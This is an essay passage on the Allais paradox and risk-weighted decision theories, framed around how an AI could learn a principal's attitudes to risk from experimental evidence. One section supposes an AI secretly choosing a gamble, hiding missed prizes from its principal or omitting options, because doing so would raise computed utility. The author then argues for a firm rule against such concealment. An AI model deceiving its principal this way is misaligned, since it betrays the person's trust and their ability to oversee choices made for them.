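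With finer descriptions of outcomes, the formal theory no longer settles whether Allais's choices are rational. The choices are consistent if it is rational to mind having missed a sure million and violate independence if it isn't, but the axioms don't determine whether it is. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) makes a related point against Broome, arguing that decision theory assumes the description already captures everything relevant to the person and so can't be used to judge whether the description is legitimate.

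Broome's rule can also misdescribe people. Schwarz imagines someone who prefers x to y when rationality requires indifference, and who will pay to get x. By Broome's rule, x and y must have the same utility, so paying for x violates expected utility. Schwarz finds it more natural to say that this person has an irrational desire and pursues it perfectly well. The philosopher James Dreier objected, and Baccelli and Mongin agree, that a theorist may find a good reason that would make someone's choices consistent, but it may not be that person's reason, in which case the violation is real. If they had to adopt one rule, Baccelli and Mongin would distinguish outcomes only when the person actually prefers one to the other.

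Schwarz would impose no substantive limits. He accepts that any behaviour fits the theory, since one can always imagine someone whose only goal is to behave that way. He doesn't see this as a defect, because philosophers use expected utility as a general account of how to pursue any goal, while economists want a model that predicts what people will buy. He considers the dispute between the two groups largely verbal.

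I think that is a fair defence of the philosophers' theory, but it doesn't much help an AI, which needs to predict what its principal would choose in cases it hasn't seen.

If outcomes can be divided finely enough to fit any choice the principal might make next, the theory can't predict that choice. The AI therefore needs to limit how finely it divides outcomes, and the differences this principal cares about are a better guide to that limit than the differences a philosopher thinks they may reasonably care about.

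### What the AI would maximize

An AI that accepted the disappointment account would use the utilities in the table and choose A and D, as the principal wants. It would not need a weighting function or have to treat the principal's choices as mistakes. It would assign utilities to whole situations, including the chances the principal missed. But an AI can often change parts of a situation other than the money, such as what the principal finds out.

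Suppose the AI chooses between A and B for the principal and reports only how much money has arrived. If disappointment is a feeling, a principal who never hears about the other prizes won't have it. Every outcome then keeps its plain utility, B is worth 1.09, and the AI should choose B. But if the principal minds the missed chance itself, as people may mind that Ann never had a chance at the kidney, A is still better even if the principal never hears about the other prizes. Choices between ordinary gambles don't show which case holds, because people usually know what they could have won. The AI would have to ask whether the principal would still mind a missed chance if they never found out about it.

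If only the feeling matters, the AI has a reason to hide information from the principal. Secretly choosing B beats the best open choice by 0.09. If ticket 1 then comes up, concealing what the principal lost is worth 1.09, more than the plain utility of a million dollars. The AI could also leave the sure million off the list of options it presents.

Most people would object to this, and a utility over whole situations can include the objection as a penalty for being deceived. But the penalty prevents concealment only if it outweighs the benefit of hiding in every case and the AI estimates it correctly. A firm rule against concealment is safer, with an exception for principals who ask not to be told. Someone who has sold their shares may prefer not to hear how the price has moved since, and an AI that respects this isn't deceiving them.

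This utility is also much harder to learn than one over money. With three sums of money, fixing the zero and the unit leaves one number to find, the utility of $1 million. The table's eight outcomes leave six, and every new lottery can add more. Without a rule connecting these utilities, the principal's past choices reveal nothing about the utilities in the next lottery.

The standard gamble doesn't solve this, because it would require the AI to offer "nothing, after a 99% chance of at least a million" as a sure thing, and nobody who was certain to get nothing could have had that chance. Bradley and Stefánsson mention a similar conflict between Broome's proposal and Savage's framework, which lets any outcome occur in any state. Asking directly may not work either. Baccelli and Mongin think it fruitless to ask an Allais chooser whether the two kinds of nothing are different outcomes, since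 the distinction is the theorist's own. The chooser might well say that they would have regretted B, but that doesn't show how the regret affects their utility.

The disappointment formula makes the task manageable again, because the AI would need only the utility of $1 million and perhaps one more number for how strongly the principal feels disappointment, and it could estimate both from a few gambles. It would still not know whether the formula or the squared weights correctly explained the choices. It would learn more by asking whether the principal would take A even if they were sure never to learn what else B could have paid. A principal who would switch to B wanted to avoid feeling disappointed, while one who would stay with A minds the missed chance itself or simply doesn't want to run the risk.

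## The view that risk attitudes are rational and should be respected

A principal might take A even if they would never learn what else B could have paid. They may just be unwilling to risk a sure million, rather than mistaken or afraid of disappointment. Allais thought a rational person could choose that way, and Buchak agrees.

### Allais's argument about prudent people

Allais turned to his lottery problems after more abstract arguments had failed. At the Paris conference in May 1952, he raised mathematical objections to expected utility, but neither Savage nor the economist Paul Samuelson conceded. According to Mongin, the lottery problems do not appear in the discussions there. Allais seems to have tried them on Savage in a private conversation, and he worked on the written version that summer. In the article he published in 1953, he argues in four steps.

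1. Expected utility does not describe how real people choose. Nearly everyone at the conference accepted this, including Samuelson, who called the theory "rather insignificant" for that purpose.
2. What matters is whether a rational person must follow it. Axioms can't settle this, because one can equally ask whether a rational person must follow the axioms.
3. An abstract definition of rationality requires only that people have a consistent ranking of their options, use objective probabilities where there are any, and never choose a dominated option. Expected utility does not follow from these requirements.
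4. The other way to find out is to see how people who are plainly rational choose. Allais called this the "experimental definition of rationality", and the lottery problems belong here.

The example principal meets all three requirements in step 3.

Mongin thinks Allais cared more about whether the person was rational than about whether the choices were. On this reading, a rational person follows general rules that they have thought through and will defend against an opponent. "Don't gamble with a fortune you already have" could be such a rule. This supports the weaker conclusion that a rational person may choose A and D. Allais was tempted by the stronger conclusion that obeying expected utility could be irrational for a very prudent person, but supporting it would require a rule that only A and D satisfy.

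Allais's own evidence was limited. He sent a questionnaire to people he considered rational, gave a shorter one to his seminar, and analysed about a hundred replies. In 1979 he reported that 46% of respondents violated expected utility in the main problem, a minority even in this hand-picked group. Kahneman and Tversky published *Prospect Theory* that same year. According to Mongin, that paper is the source of the now standard reading of Allais's problem as an experiment that refutes expected utility as a description of behaviour.

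### What utilities and probabilities leave open

Buchak argues from what it takes to pursue one's ends well, whatever they are. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) describes someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), 50% of doing moderately well (4), 29% of doing very well (6) and 1% of spectacular success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximizer joins it. Someone who squares the probabilities of doing at least as well as each outcome values the start-up at 3.10 and takes the stable job. Someone who takes the square roots of those probabilities values it at 4.88 and is keen to join.

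All three people want the same things equally strongly and agree about the odds, but they differ in how much security they would give up for a chance of doing very well. Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that everyone has to settle this before they can choose, because it doesn't follow from what they want and how likely each option is to bring it about. Under expected utility theory, everyone must settle it the same way, by considering only the average. Buchak thinks rationality doesn't require a particular trade-off here, just as it doesn't require particular desires, and that anyone who disagrees needs to give an argument.

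The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that explaining people's caution only by a utility that flattens out as they get richer has strange consequences. Suppose someone at any level of wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If they maximize expected utility, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least one eleventh with every $210 of wealth. At that rate, no gain can be worth more than 2,310 times what an extra dollar is worth to them now. Rabin's full calculation shows that this person must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Someone who values every dollar equally and squares the probabilities also refuses the small bet, but will risk $1,000 for a gain of more than $3,000.

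Armendt notes in *On Risk and Rationality* that Rabin's result requires the person to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, or at least over a wide range. Armendt might refuse it today but would take it if $100,000 richer. This weakens Rabin's argument about one person at one time, though Allais's choices still don't fit any utility function. Pettigrew criticizes Buchak's theory but grants in *Buchak on risk and rationality* that it seems rational to prefer £50 to a 50% chance of £100, even when every pound is worth the same to the person.

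### A risk function is not a distorted probability

Buchak's formula is the rank-dependent one, with a risk function r in place of the weighting function w. In prospect theory, w describes how people respond to probabilities, including any mistakes they make. Buchak's r instead represents how a person goes about getting what they want when they can't be sure of getting it, which is neither a belief about the odds nor a desire for more or less risk.

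This is only a change of name unless the theory separates r from belief. Quiggin's version took the probabilities as given, and Schmeidler's capacity combines a person's beliefs and caution in a single number for each event. Buchak instead infers a probability, a risk function r and a utility from the person's preferences. The preferences determine the probability and r uniquely, and they determine the utility except for its zero and unit.

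The theorem weakens expected utility's rule about trade-offs. Consider someone who makes the following judgements about bets on a fair coin.

| First bet (heads / tails) | Second bet (heads / tails) | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $150 | $0 / $170 | Equally good |
| $110 / $150 | $100 / $170 | Equally good |
| $10 / $50 | $0 / $70 | Equally good |
| $110 / $50 | $100 / $70 | Second is better |

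In the first three rows, an extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails. The first two rows suggest that going from nothing to $10 matters as much as going from $100 to $110. Under the expected-utility rule, the two steps must then be interchangeable in every bet, so the last row should also be a tie. But heads gives the worse result in the first three rows and the better one in the last. This person will give up $20 from the better result to add $10 to the worse one, but won't give up $20 from the worse result to add $10 to the better one. Buchak's axiom uses trade-offs to infer utility only when the events, ordered from worst result to best, are in the same order in every bet, and it allows all four judgements.

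The person might instead be a pessimist who thinks heads becomes less likely whenever it pays well. Another axiom rules this out by requiring that if the person would rather get the better of two prizes on one event than on another, they have the same preference between the events whatever the two prizes are. Their beliefs then don't change with the prizes, which leaves their attitude to risk as the explanation.

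An AI therefore shouldn't treat every measured weighting function as a risk function. A principal may give an unlikely danger extra weight because they picture it vividly, but reject that extra weight when asked about it. Another may say that they care more about how things go in the worse cases, which is the attitude Buchak defends. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) cites a study by Adam Oliver that put Allais's problems in terms of health. Of 38 people, 14 made Allais's choices, and seven of those 14 explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons that suggested an unstable sense of what counts as a loss, and three gave a mix of both. Seven people are too few to show how common each reason is, but their answers show that the same choices can call for different treatment.

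### Estimates, stakes and coin tosses

In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew objects that such people's preferences conflict with their own estimates of what their options are worth, and he counts this against any departure from expected utility. Someone who estimates the start-up at 4.01 and the stable job at 4, but takes the job, seems to choose what they consider worse. On Buchak's account, though, 4.01 estimates how much utility the start-up will produce, not how good it is as a means to the person's ends. Pettigrew's objection works only if a good means is one with high average utility, which is what he and Buchak disagree about.

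Armendt's main objection is harder to answer. Buchak lets people choose their risk function but requires them to use the same one for everything. Armendt compares this to a law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, as long as they do it the same way on every road. Suppose a person could gain or lose 10 units of utility on one gamble, about what an unexpected $100 is worth, and a billion on another, where the loss is something like death by torture. If the odds are the same for both, Buchak's theory requires the person to be equally cautious about both, though it seems quite reasonable to be more cautious about torture. Buchak has suggested that people who used different functions in different areas of life would have trouble comparing gambles across them, but Armendt doubts that this is a reason to have only one.

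In 2023, the philosophers Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson defended an alternative that avoids this requirement. Weighted-linear utility attaches the weights to outcomes instead of to ranks:

V = Σ pᵢk(xᵢ)u(xᵢ) / Σ pᵢk(xᵢ),

where k(x) is the extra attention that outcome x gets. If k is the same for every outcome, the formula reduces to expected utility. A cautious person gives bad outcomes a larger k, and can give ruin a very large one while treating small wins and losses almost equally.

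Bottomley and Williamson also want to restore a condition called betweenness, under which someone who finds two options equally good doesn't mind letting a coin decide between them. The example principal violates it, because they value a sure million and a 70.7% chance of $5 million at 1 each, but a coin toss between the two at only 0.85. The toss is understandably worse than the sure million, but it is harder to see why it is worse than the gamble, since it halves the chance of ending up with nothing. The same violation explains their choice of A. They prefer L, the 10/11 chance of $5 million, to a sure million, and B differs from A only in giving an 11% chance of getting L instead of the million, yet they prefer A.

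Under weighted-linear utility, the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts, so this can't happen. The theory still permits Allais's choices. Suppose someone assigns nothing, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and weights of 10, 1 and 0.8. They choose A over B, because A is worth 1 and B 0.98, and D over C, because D is worth 0.018 and C 0.012. They would also keep the sure million if offered L.

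With this repair, choices among gambles no longer determine whether $1 million is halfway in utility between nothing and $5 million. Utilities of 0, 1.2 and 2 with weights of 8, 1 and 0.96 rank every lottery over these outcomes exactly as the original numbers do. An AI can choose among gambles correctly with either set of numbers, but it can't use the utilities without the weights. Buchak's theory does fix the halfway point if the principal's preferences satisfy its axioms.

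### How much of a life to count

People who maximize expected utility can simplify a decision by replacing any uncertain part of an option with its expected utility, and they will get the same answer. R. A. Briggs objects that people who follow Buchak's theory cannot simplify decisions this way. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that this does not show that they are irrational.

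*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) shows how much a gamble's value can depend on how its outcomes are grouped. Suppose a person weights each increase in utility over the next-worst outcome by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units of utility is then worth 5/9. If the person first combines the two lower outcomes into one, valued at 1/4 as an even chance of 0 or 1, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Buchak accepts that her theory gives correct answers only when the outcomes include everything the person cares about.

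That creates a problem for Allais's sure million. Someone who wins it may still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit, so A is a gamble over how their life will go. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With squared probabilities, A was then worth 0.887 and B 0.900, and D still beat C, so the theory recommended B and D, as expected utility does. Allais's pattern returned with slightly more caution and a standard deviation of 0.1, but a spread that small makes it practically certain that no misfortune would cancel out the benefit of the million.

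Buchak replied that a million mainly protects people against the worst outcomes, so the curves should be lopsided. Allais's pattern then returns under less extreme assumptions. Buchak also argued that people treat Allais's problems as thought experiments, in which a million is simply a good result. If this is a mistake, they have applied sensible reasoning to the wrong case, and the theory still captures that reasoning. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, found technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

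The second reply is a decent defence of the reasoning, but it doesn't tell an AI what to do when real money is at stake. With the same risk function, the AI picks A if it squares the probabilities of the three prizes, but may well pick B if it squares the probabilities of the ways the principal's life might go. The principal probably had the prizes in mind when they said they wanted A. Before the AI overrides them because of their own attitude to risk, it should ask whether they meant to be cautious about the money or about their life as a whole.

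### What respect requires of an AI

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate why an AI acting for people must account for their attitudes to risk. In their example, Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner out. Both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An AI given only their tastes and the odds would have to make the same choice for both.

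The same thing can happen when the stakes are much higher. Two patients with the same illness each give full recovery a utility of 10, living with stable symptoms 6, and getting worse 0, and they agree on the chances of each outcome.

| | Recovery | Stable | Worse | Expected utility | Value with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| Surgery | 70% | 10% | 20% | 7.6 | 5.8 |

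If one patient maximizes expected utility and the other squares the probabilities, the AI should arrange surgery for the first and medication for the second. An AI that knew only the utilities would send both to surgery, exposing the second to an unwanted one-in-five chance of getting worse. The AI also needs a fairly accurate estimate of each patient's risk function. If the second patient's true exponent were 1.8 instead of 2, surgery would be worth 6.12 to them, more than medication, and they should have it.

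As with ambiguity, the AI should take the attitude from the patient but correct any probabilities that the evidence contradicts.

The AI must also look at the full range of results. Suppose the 6 for medication turns out to be an average, with 60% of patients recovering and 40% getting worse. Its expected utility is still 6, so nothing changes for the patient who maximizes expected utility. But the cautious patient squares the probabilities, which makes medication worth only 10 × 0.6² = 3.6, so that patient should now have the surgery.

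## Whether the choices reveal settled preferences

An AI that sends a patient to surgery if their exponent is 1.8, and gives them medication if it is 2, assumes that the patient has an exponent, which may be false. Few people have ever had to weigh a 70% chance of recovery against a 20% chance of getting worse, and someone asked to do so may form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A differently worded question might then have produced a different preference. If people answer this way, the patient had no view before the AI asked, so the AI has no attitude to respect or error to correct.

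### Experiments that reverse the pattern

If Allais's choices came from a settled attitude, they should turn up reliably. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. People who chose A and D significantly outnumbered those who made the opposite violation, B and C, in 38 of the experiments. The B and C group was significantly larger in 16, and neither group was significantly larger in the other 27.

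Six of the experiments in Blavatskyy and colleagues' data show how far the results vary. Conlisk published the first two in 1989, Huck and Müller the next three in 2012, and Baillon and colleagues the last in 2016.

| Participants and design | Top prize, in 2010 dollars | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, ordinary lotteries | $8.8 million, imaginary | 44% | 7% |
| Students, lotteries split into three steps | $8.8 million, imaginary | 11% | 17% |
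| Dutch public | $5.7 million, imaginary | 34% | 16% |
| Dutch public | $28, real | 19% | 7% |
| Students | $28, real | 7% | 1% |
| Students, different probabilities | $23, real | 3% | 56% |

Some of this variation is compatible with settled preferences. Under Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting function, a person chooses A and D only if the utilities of the top and middle prizes are fairly close. When the prizes are $28 and about $6, hardly anyone's utilities are that close, so the theory predicts B and D. It also predicts the reanalysis's finding that Allais's pattern is more common when the middle prize is close to the top one.

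The first two rows are harder to explain this way, because the prizes and the overall chances of winning them were the same. Conlisk changed only how the students learned the chances, and most of the violations in Allais's direction disappeared.

The last row is a problem for the weighting theories as well as for expected utility. In that experiment, B gave a 20% chance of the top prize, a 55% chance of the middle one and a 25% chance of nothing. C gave a 45% chance of the middle prize, and D a 20% chance of the top one. To choose B and C, a rank-dependent person must gain less from raising the chance of at least the middle prize from 75% to 100% than from raising it from 20% to 45%. For the example principal, who squares probabilities, the first increase is worth 0.44 of the utility of the middle prize and the second 0.16. With the median weighting function, the figures are 0.43 and 0.13.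 No choice of utilities produces B and C under either weighting, yet more than half of the students chose them.

The same three economists reanalysed 143 common-ratio designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. The usual pattern, choosing a sure thing first and then the larger but less likely prize, appeared in 85 designs, disappeared in 43 and reversed in 15. For the second choice, a typical design cuts both chances of winning to a quarter of their original values. Cutting them to a hundredth, as Allais did, makes the pattern about 13 percentage points more likely, and stating the chances outright instead of in stages adds about 21 points. An inverse-S weighting function can explain the first effect but not the second.

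The two reanalyses differ on the effect of stakes. Larger real prizes made Allais's pattern more common but the common-ratio pattern less common. No Allais experiment with prizes in the millions paid real money, so those experiments are weak evidence about what people would do with a fortune at stake.

### How noise can imitate a preference

People often answer the same question differently a few minutes later. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) argues that such random variation can produce the common-ratio pattern in someone who has no underlying preference for it. Suppose a person maximizes expected utility, with a utility of 1 for $4,000 and 0.9 for $3,000.

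1. The first choice is between a sure $3,000, worth 0.9, and an 80% chance of $4,000, worth 0.8. The sure thing leads by 0.1.
2. The second choice cuts both chances to a quarter, so the options are worth 0.225 and 0.2. The safer one still leads, but only by 0.025.
3. Each time, the person misjudges the difference by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lead has shrunk but the errors haven't.
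4. With normally distributed errors, the person takes the sure $3,000 84% of the time, but the 25% chance of $3,000 only 60% of the time.
5. If the two errors are independent, 34% of the person's pairs of answers show the common-ratio pattern and 10% show the reverse.

An experimenter would find more than three violations in Allais's direction for every one in the opposite direction, even though this person's utility never changed. If the person had slightly preferred the 80% chance, the same errors would have made the reverse pattern more common. The result therefore depends on how attractive the experimenter makes the sure thing.

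McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked participants to state amounts instead of making choices. A participant might say what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Someone who maximizes expected utility should name the same sum twice. Errors make both answers vary, but under fairly common assumptions they don't make one systematically higher than the other. Someone whose preferences match Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates would name about $2,270 the first time and $3,530 the second, a difference that would be easy to detect.

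In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference of this kind. They also gave the same people ordinary pairs of choices and showed that noise could produce the usual pattern even in people whose valuations showed no such preference. But individuals varied a lot, and their valuations helped to predict their choices, so some people may well have the preference even though the group doesn't.

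The result is not evidence against the example principal. That principal's squared weights never produce the common-ratio pattern, and the principal would also name the same sum twice.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, dispute both the argument and the new test. The argument assumes a separate error in the value of each lottery, so on almost every occasion the person acts on values that violate independence. If instead the person's utility for money varies from moment to moment and they maximize expected utility each time, each momentary utility ranks both pairs the same way. The person should then choose A exactly as often as C, so this kind of noise can't produce the pattern. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that under some kinds of noise the average valuations can differ even when people maximize expected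 utility.

They recommend looking for a change of majority. The person in the numbered example chooses the safer option most of the time in both problems, so this test correctly finds no violation. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs still show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, both figures are 10%, partly because they used a wider range of prizes and probabilities, many of which wouldn't produce the effect even if prospect theory were true.

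The majority test works better for one person answering many times than for a group. Suppose 55% of a group mildly prefer A, by twice the size of a typical error, while the other 45% prefer B so strongly that they almost never choose A. About 54% of the group will choose A. Cutting both chances to a quarter of their original size makes those with the mild preference err more often, and only about 38% of the whole group will choose C. The majority changes even though everyone maximizes expected utility, apart from errors. Some of the 41% could have arisen this way.

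McGranaghan's team has since changed its emphasis. A seminar abstract on Caltech's website reports small but significant common-ratio preferences, and systematic preferences opposite to the ones Allais described in problems like his original one. It concludes that people like mixtures of lotteries, which the example principal dislikes. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), the team says that no prominent theory explains all its results. That would be strange if the answers were only noise, but it also gives an AI little reason to adopt any of the existing formulas.

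### Lotteries with the risk removed

Besides random error, the pattern may arise because people find lotteries hard to evaluate. They may make the same mistakes in any task that is equally hard. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with tasks that were similarly difficult but involved no risk.

Participants saw, for example, 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 and 10 empty. In the lottery, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In what Oprea called the lottery's mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who values every dollar equally and squares probabilities should value the lottery at $20.25 and the mirror at $22.50. Anyone who values the mirror at less than $22.50 has made a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

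The 184 participants in the main experiment made such mistakes, undervaluing mirrors in which most boxes held $25 and overvaluing those in which few did, as people do with likely and unlikely gains. The pattern reversed for losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one task tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, as people would if the patterns came only from their attitudes to risk. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, and that policy should not cater to them.

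In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) blamed a confusing experiment instead. Participants first answered four questions about how a lottery paid and four about how a mirror paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn pointed to a further sign of confusion in Oprea's experiment, where about 21% of participants valued a clearly worse prospect more highly, such as a 10% chance of $25 over a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. He also explained how confused people could give answers that fit prospect theory. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90% chance,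 which is worth $22.50. They will do the same with the mirrors, so careless answers would produce the correlation too.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) pointed out that the finding disappears only at the median. Even among participants who answered every question correctly, the average valuation of mirrors deviated from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors still correlated with those of lotteries. About three quarters of the wrong valuations were in that direction. Oprea also said that the questions were meant to train participants, and that errors fell sharply as they got feedback.

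Both sides can be right about the numbers. If just over half of the careful participants value a mirror correctly, the median is correct even if the others' errors shift the average. But that shift doesn't show that complexity caused the errors, because random answers would move the average in the same direction.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepted that people can show these patterns when no risk is involved, but denied that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had based the theory on general principles of perception, which apply to brightness and temperature as well as to gambles, and never said the resulting choices were rational. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities but doesn't replace the weighting.

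This is a good defence of prospect theory as a description of what people do, but it doesn't help Buchak or anyone who wants an AI to respect the weighting. Wakker cites the 2001 correction, which removes the weighting before an AI or a physician acts, as a good use of the theory.

### What remains when people understand the task

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough follow-up so far, covering more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30, or between the same two options with both chances divided by five. Other tasks had the same structure but paid a fixed amount that participants had to calculate. In some versions, participants first filled in a form stating what each coloured ticket would pay and how likely it was, so the experimenters could see who had understood.

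The common-ratio effect appears here as a gap, in percentage points, between how often people chose the safer option before and after the cut.

| Version | Gap with risk | Gap without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Form filled in after all the choices | 17 | 14 |
| Form filled in before each choice | 15 | 6 |
| Same, counting only riskless tasks whose forms showed no risk | – | 4 |
| Oprea's format, with a reminder that riskless tasks involve no risk | 10 | 2 |

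The first row looks like Oprea's result, but the gap without risk shrinks as fewer people mistake the riskless tasks for lotteries. That gap was 23 points among participants whose forms showed they had made this mistake. The gap with risk persisted in every version and was slightly larger among people who made no comprehension errors.

These results also count against parts of Oprea's reply. If errors on the questions only identified inattentive people who take shortcuts everywhere, those people should have shown the effect more strongly in the risky tasks too, but they didn't. In the main experiment, early errors predicted later misunderstandings despite the feedback.

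This is good evidence that most of the gap in the risky tasks doesn't come from the mistake people make with mirrors, but it doesn't prove that the gap reflects a preference. In the riskless tasks, where there was a right answer, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the form correctly, so understanding a task doesn't guarantee a good choice. The stakes were also small, with a largest prize of only $30.

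Asking people how sure they are doesn't settle the question either, because they might report the risk instead of any doubt about their decision. Participants who rated their confidence in a risky choice below 50 out of 100 showed a 15-point gap in the opposite direction, while the others showed the usual effect. This might suggest the effect reflects what people really want. But when Bernheim and colleagues asked participants why they lacked confidence, the most common reason was that they couldn't know what they would get.

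Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, asked 206 people a further question. In about three quarters of the cases where not knowing the outcome was the main reason, people said it made them unsure which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber suggest that unusual choices may then be sensible responses to not quite knowing what one prefers, rather than mistakes or unusual preferences. A principal like that has some kind of preference but only a rough idea of it, so the AI will get only a rough idea too.

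### Tests of the weighting theories on a larger scale

The patterns that prospect theory describes have held up well when researchers repeat the original questions. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems came out as before, though some effects were smaller. The original results are therefore very unlikely to have been a fluke. But repeating the same questions can't show whether people would answer the same way if the experimenter presented the questions differently.

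In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) varied the questions much more, using thousands of different pairs of gambles. A theory with weighted probabilities predicted the choices better than expected utility did, and a theory in which the utilities and weights could change with the pair on offer did better still. This is a difficulty for an AI meant to learn one utility function and one weighting function and use them everywhere.

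Their participants also answered each question five times in a row. Enke and Graeber analyzed 948 of the problems and found that more people changed their answer at least once when a gamble's outcome could vary more, with a correlation of 0.53. People therefore tended to be least consistent about the riskiest gambles, where an AI would most need to know their attitude to risk.

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank, the part of the theory that Quiggin introduced. Suppose a lottery has a 40% chance of prize X, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, and Y is larger than Z. If X is the largest prize, the median weighting function gives Y a weight of 0.16. If X falls between Y and Z, Y becomes the largest prize and its weight rises to 0.32, while the weight of Z doesn't change. The theory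 therefore predicts that people will give up about twice as much of Z for the same small increase in Y. Bernheim and Sprenger asked people to make such trade-offs and found that the trade-offs hardly changed with rank, although the weights did depend non-linearly on the probabilities.

This is serious evidence against rank-dependent utility as a description of people. It doesn't support returning to the older theory that weights each probability separately, because people also failed to make the dominated choices that theory predicts. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complicated lotteries, and like certainty partly because it is simple. Such a person would often choose A over B, but a weighting function estimated from two-outcome gambles would mislead an AI about what they wanted from gambles with three or more outcomes.

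### Telling noise, complexity and preference apart

An AI that serves one person for years can ask that person many times in different ways, which these experiments mostly couldn't do. If its principal has chosen A and D once, the possible causes of those choices would produce different results in further tests.

| Cause of the first answers | Both choices repeated on many occasions | A riskless version that the principal understands |
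|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually the same pair as expected utility recommends | Errors in both directions |
| Difficulty | Usually A and D | Errors in the same direction as with risk |
| Attitude to risk | Usually A and D | Few errors |

The repetitions need to be far enough apart that the principal isn't just remembering the last answer. The riskless version is useful only if the AI has checked that the principal knows it is riskless. The riskless version should also use choices between two options instead of a scale, so that careless answers don't resemble the pattern prospect theory predicts.

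The AI can also make the choice easier, for example by working out the overall chances of each outcome or the average payoff. A principal who then switches to B may have chosen A because B was hard to evaluate. But Bernheim and colleagues warn that people may respond to a fact simply because someone has drawn attention to it, so a switch after the AI mentions the average doesn't prove the first choice was a mistake.

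None of these causes fits a principal who reliably chooses A and D when the AI states the chances outright, but B and D when it describes the same chances in stages. Asking again won't resolve the conflict, because each answer is stable. Unless the principal can say which description reflects what they care about, they have no single attitude for the AI to find. They may or may not settle on one after hearing the arguments.

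Even if a person has a real attitude to risk, measuring it takes many answers. Suppose they value every dollar equally. An even chance of $100 is then worth $25 to them if their exponent is 2 and about $28.70 if it is 1.8. If their answers to that question vary with a standard deviation of $10, the AI needs around 30 independent answers to tell the two exponents apart, and the patient's treatment depended on which one was right.

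## Whether people keep their choices after hearing the case against them

A principal who reliably chooses A and D may never have noticed that the two choices conflict. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed judging such choices by whether people regret them after seeing them analysed, the test that Al-Najjar and Weinstein applied to Ellsberg's choices. To apply this test, an experimenter explains the axiom, shows people how their choices violate it, and lets them choose again. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that if people revise their choices, education may rescue expected utility as a standard of rationality, but if they don't, expected utility may be the wrong standard for them. The answer can differ from person to person, which suits an AI that acts for one principal at a time.

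Both sides have reason to accept the test. Savage in effect applied it to himself when he gave up D, and his supporters expected reasonable people to do the same once someone had explained the axiom properly. Allais expected prudent people to keep A and D even when they understood the argument against doing so. But someone who doesn't understand the explanation will also keep their choices, and Gilboa recognized that such a person passes the test too.

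### Arguing with people about Allais's problems

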